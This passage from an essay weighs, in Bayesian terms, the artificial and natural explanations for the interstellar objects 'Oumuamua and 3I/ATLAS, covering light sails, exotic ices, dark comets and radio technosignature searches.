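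Some of the arguments for a sail conflict with each other. Bialy and Loeb took the lack of detectable heat to suggest a very reflective surface, and explained the reddish colour by a layer of interstellar dust. But a sail dusty enough to look like a comet would probably not be very reflective. The review team denied that 'Oumuamua needed to be shiny. Spitzer's failure to detect it is consistent with a surface that reflects anywhere from 1% to 50% of the light, and the most likely value, about 10%, is normal for small bodies in the solar system.

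Guesses about motives cannot raise the likelihood much. Loeb has suggested that the builders chose a slow speed to hide which star they came from, or that 'Oumuamua was one of a network of buoys. Sutter objects that one can attribute any intention to aliens to fill a gap in the theory. Adding a motive makes the speed more probable but lowers the prior, just as adding the sail did in Ćirković's question.

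### The rocket booster 2020 SO

Loeb's best comparison for 'Oumuamua is 2020 SO, a stray rocket booster from an old Moon mission. Sunlight pushed the booster noticeably because its thin metal walls gave it a large surface area for its mass, although nobody had designed it as a sail. Loeb concludes that astronomers can tell a thin artificial object from a rock by its motion, and he asks who made 'Oumuamua.

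The booster shows that an artefact can move in this way, so the light-sail hypothesis is not just an invention to fit one object. It also shows that an artefact need not be a working sail to move this way, which supports the debris version of the hypothesis. But we learn from it only that the motion is probable if the object is a thin artefact. To infer an artefact from the motion, we also need to know how often natural objects move like this and how common artefacts are among the objects in question.

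Those numbers are very different in the two cases. People have left many boosters in orbits near Earth's, so a booster was a reasonable guess for 2020 SO and didn't require assuming a new kind of object. An object that arrived from another star at 26 kilometres per second could not be a human rocket. If it were artificial, it would have to be alien, and we have no known alien artefacts to count.

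### The natural explanations and what they cost

The missing gas makes an ordinary comet a poor explanation for 'Oumuamua, but the strength of the push is less of a problem. The force from escaping gas depends on a comet's surface area and its mass depends on its volume, so a comet one tenth as wide accelerates about ten times as much. Escaping gas typically pushes a comet about 0.01% as strongly as the Sun's gravity pulls it. The figure for 'Oumuamua was about 0.1%, and its small size could explain much of the difference. A natural explanation therefore mainly has to account for why nobody saw the gas, or how the object could accelerate without any.

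Seligman and Laughlin (2020), in *Evidence that 1I/2017 U1 ('Oumuamua) was composed of molecular hydrogen ice*, proposed that the object contained a large amount of frozen hydrogen. Hydrogen turns to gas very easily and would have escaped unseen from the whole sunlit surface. The loss of ice would also have flattened the object, much as a bar of soap becomes thinner with use. This explanation requires a kind of body that nobody has ever observed, which would have to form in an extremely cold cloud of gas and survive the journey. Thiem Hoang and Loeb considered a likely source cloud about 17,000 light-years away. At 30 kilometres per second the journey takes about 170 million years, but Wright and Desch say that radiation would destroy a hydrogen iceberg of this size in roughly 50 million. The source would therefore have to be closer, or the iceberg much larger at the start.

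Nitrogen ice is a less exotic material, since it covers much of Pluto. Steven Desch and Alan Jackson proposed in 2021 that 'Oumuamua was a chip from the surface of a Pluto-like body around another star. Their explanation requires that the body formed a crust of nitrogen ice, that other objects struck it and broke pieces off, and that a giant planet threw the pieces out of the system. Astronomers think something similar happened in our own solar system, so none of these steps is very improbable on its own.

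The main objection is that the galaxy would need an implausibly large mass of Pluto-like bodies to make such fragments common enough for us to see one, as Amir Siraj and Loeb calculated. Desch and Jackson instead calculated a mass consistent with what the Sun's outer belt is thought to have lost. Wright and Desch call the fragment explanation fully consistent with the evidence, though Desch helped devise it.

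A third proposal keeps Bialy and Loeb's idea that sunlight pushed the object, but replaces the sail with a very loose clump of dust or ice. Loeb says the clump would have to be, on average, about 100 times less dense than air. Dust and ice are familiar, and small loose clumps may well form around young stars, but nobody has seen one 100 metres wide. It would also have had to hold together as the Sun heated it to hundreds of degrees, and we should probably have seen dust coming off it.

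*Acceleration of 1I/'Oumuamua from radiolytically produced H2 in H2O ice* (Bergner and Seligman, 2023) explains the object's acceleration with nothing more unusual than water ice. During the long journey between the stars, cosmic rays (fast particles from space) break up some of the water molecules, producing hydrogen that stays trapped in the ice until sunlight warms it. The escaping hydrogen then pushes the object, but telescopes cannot easily see it. Because this happens only near the surface, it would noticeably affect a very small body but not an ordinary large comet.

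Of the four proposals, this one assumes the fewest new kinds of thing, but it still has to produce enough gas. *Implications of evaporative cooling by H2 for 1I/'Oumuamua* (2023) objects that Bergner and Seligman left out the cooling effect of the escaping hydrogen. Colder ice would release less gas, so the mechanism may be too weak. Physicists can calculate this effect and measure it in a laboratory, so the objection is easier to settle than a question about what aliens would want.

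#### Bodies that accelerate without a visible coma

In February 2023 Darryl Seligman and other astronomers reported that six small bodies in our solar system accelerate more than gravity alone can explain but show no coma or tail. Astronomers call these bodies dark comets, and according to Wright and Desch, many of them seem to be no larger than 'Oumuamua.

Before the dark comets were discovered, a push without a visible coma seemed to distinguish artefacts from natural bodies of this size. The dark comets greatly weakened that contrast. They orbit the Sun, so nobody needs to suppose that aliens sent them, and there are too many for them all to be strange accidents. They do not show which of the four proposals is right, or even that the same process pushed 'Oumuamua, whose acceleration was unusually strong. But they support the appeal to a natural process that we cannot see, because such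 processes evidently operate on small bodies near us.

### From possible to probable

The 2019 review team concluded that all the observations were consistent with a purely natural origin and found "no compelling evidence to favor an alien explanation". To explain the push on 'Oumuamua, the team suggested that it was rich in water and poor in carbon compounds. It would have needed at least 15 times less cyanogen (a compound of carbon and nitrogen) than a typical comet. That is unusual, but two known comets had 25 and 72 times less than is typical.

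Christopher Cowie complained that the team had shown that a natural explanation was possible, not that it was probable. *Arguing About Extraterrestrial Intelligence* points out that the review lists the object's shape, rotation and origin as open questions, although these are among the features that led Loeb to doubt a natural origin. The team's explanation also required a comet with about ten times less carbon dioxide than any known comet. Loeb had never denied that a comet could have all these features, but he had said that it was extremely improbable.

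The complaint fairly describes much of the 2019 review, but it is less fair to the review's argument about the orbit. A successful prediction shows that the observation was probable for a natural object, not just possible.

Cowie rejected the artefact hypothesis because its prior probability is unknown. In *The 'Oumuamua Controversy*, he also uses a thought experiment to show how little the case for an artefact depends on a light sail. If the push on 'Oumuamua had fallen with the cube of its distance from the Sun, sunlight could not have caused it and the sail would be refuted, but the case for an artefact would survive. He seems right that defenders would then propose some other device. But the artefact hypothesis should then become less probable, because it would lose the share of its prior probability that came from the sail.

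We can calculate how good a natural explanation has to be. We assume that an artefact had a 0.4% chance of staying visible, as Zhou and colleagues found for a flat sail, and, generously, that it was certain to have all of 'Oumuamua's other features. The table gives the prior probability an artefact would need to be as probable as a natural object.

| What we assume about natural objects | Likelihood of the observations | Prior an artefact needs for even odds |
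|---|---|---|
| Loeb's product for ordinary comets | One in a trillion | One in 4 billion |
| The steady spin and smooth path have one cause | One in a billion | One in 4 million |
| We leave out the spin and the path as too uncertain | One in a million | One in 4,000 |
| 1% of interstellar objects are unfamiliar icy bodies, and a tenth of those would look like this | One in 1,000 | One in 5 |

If Loeb's product were right and ordinary comets were the only alternative, even someone with a prior of one in a billion should think an artefact more probable. In the last row, someone with a prior of one in 1,000 should give an artefact a probability of only about 0.4%. That figure would barely change if the ordinary comet were even less probable, because the unfamiliar icy bodies supply nearly all of the natural likelihood.

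Cowie could correctly reply that nobody has measured the 1% or the tenth in the last row, and this is the weakest part of the natural case. But the row also covers unconceived alternatives, so it does not depend on hydrogen, nitrogen or any other particular ice. To reject it, a critic would have to argue that unfamiliar small bodies make up far less than 1% of interstellar objects. That would have been a bold claim when astronomers had seen only one interstellar object, and the discovery of dark comets has made it bolder.

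'Oumuamua is now too faint to observe, so there will be no better data on it. Loeb founded the Galileo Project in 2021, partly to design a spacecraft that could photograph the next object of this kind. Zhou and colleagues describe how to recognize a light sail from the ground. It should fade from view repeatedly, and sunlight should push it sideways as well as away from the Sun. An object that met these predictions would be much better evidence for a light sail than 'Oumuamua is.

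### 3I/ATLAS

Astronomers discovered 3I/ATLAS on 1 July 2025 with a telescope of the Asteroid Terrestrial-impact Last Alert System. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) reports an orbital eccentricity of 6.14 and a closest distance to the Sun of 1.36 au. Unlike 'Oumuamua, 3I/ATLAS was still approaching the Sun when astronomers found it, so they had months to plan observations.

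Later that July Adam Hibberd, Adam Crowl and Loeb suggested that 3I/ATLAS could be alien technology, perhaps hostile, although they called their paper "largely a pedagogical exercise". Their main evidence was its orbit, which lay within five degrees of the plane of Earth's orbit, with the object travelling in the opposite direction to the planets. They put the chance of this at 0.2%. The object would also pass 0.65 au from Venus, 0.19 au from Mars and 0.36 au from Jupiter. They put the chance of such a combination at 0.005% for an object on this orbit arriving at a random time. Loeb later added other anomalies, including a plume of dust that pointed towards the Sun and gas with far more nickel than iron. He rated the object at level 4, the critical threshold on the Loeb scale.

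The figure for the orbit is correct as arithmetic. The chance that a randomly tilted orbit lies within five degrees of a given plane, with the object moving backwards, is:

(1 − cos 5°) / 2 ≈ 0.0019

But an object moving in the same direction as the planets would surely have seemed at least as suspicious, and allowing for that doubles the chance to about 0.4%. We also need to know how probable a flat orbit is for an artefact. Loeb thought that 'Oumuamua might be an artefact too, although it crossed the plane of the planets steeply. If the hypothesis fits both steep and flat orbits, it cannot make a flat orbit certain.

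The approaches of 3I/ATLAS to three planets are weaker evidence for an artefact than the 0.005% probability suggests. It passed 0.65 au from Venus, or almost 100 million kilometres, which is an unlikely distance for a probe sent to visit the planet. An artefact could have passed far closer to any of the three planets, or gone to Earth instead. This particular set of distances is therefore improbable for an artefact too, so its low probability for a comet does little to distinguish between the two explanations.

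#### What the telescopes and spacecraft found

The Hubble Space Telescope photographed a cloud of dust around 3I/ATLAS in July 2025. In August the James Webb Space Telescope found that the object's gas contained about eight times as much carbon dioxide as water. That is very unusual for a comet, but the object was still too far from the Sun for water ice to evaporate freely. As it came closer, astronomers detected iron, and the ratio of nickel to iron moved towards that of ordinary comets. Spacecraft at Mars photographed its coma in early October from about 30 million kilometres away. At a press conference on 19 November, NASA officials said that all the evidence pointed to a comet.

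*The Robots are Coming* (2026), a paper on artificial intelligence in the search for civilisations, cites radio observations by the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa that recorded hydroxyl and included a search for artificial signals (technosignatures). Hydroxyl forms when sunlight breaks up water molecules, so we should expect it from a comet whose ice is evaporating.

*Periodic Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (July 2026) reports that searches with MeerKAT, the Allen Telescope Array and the Green Bank Telescope had found no credible narrowband signal. Its own search used the Chinese radio telescope FAST to look for signals that repeat at intervals, since a transmitter might not be on all the time. The earlier FAST paper, from March 2026, also says that the available evidence favours a comet.

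The radio silence is weak evidence against an artefact, because an artefact need not transmit. If one artefact in ten would have sent a signal these telescopes could detect, finding nothing multiplies the odds of an artefact by 0.9. The gas and dust are much stronger evidence, because comets almost always produce them near the Sun, whereas an artefact would do so only if somebody had hidden it in ice or given it a supply of gas to release.

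If we start with a prior of one in 1,000 for an artefact and assume that an artefact would certainly have a flat orbit, the Bayes factor for the orbit is 1 divided by 0.004, or 250. This raises the odds of an artefact to about 1 to 4. If one artefact in 100 would look this much like a comet, the gas and dust reduce the odds to 1 to 400. The radio searches, which detected no signal, reduce them further to about 1 to 440. The flat orbit was a fair reason to look more closely at 3I/ATLAS, but closer observation showed that it was a comet.

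### The two objects compared

The table gives the judgements for both objects. Figures marked as assumed are the invented ones from the calculations above. The range of priors for an artefact is also the earlier one, which reflects disagreement about how common artefacts are.

| Explanation | What it adds | Prior | Likelihood of the observations | Observation that changed its odds most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
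| 'Oumuamua as an unfamiliar icy body | A new composition, or a release of gas that telescopes cannot see | 1% (assumed) | 10% (assumed) | Solar System bodies that accelerate without a visible coma |
| 'Oumuamua as a light sail | A civilisation with its history, and a reason for the sail to be here | One in a trillion to one in 1,000 | At most 0.4% for a flat, tumbling sail | Its visibility in all 55 follow-up observations |
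| 3I/ATLAS as a comet | An unusual mixture of familiar gases | Close to 1 | High for the gas and dust, about 0.4% for the flat orbit | The gas and dust |
| 3I/ATLAS as an artefact | A civilisation with its history, and ice or gas to make the object look like a comet | One in a trillion to one in 1,000 | At most 1% (assumed) | The gas and dust |
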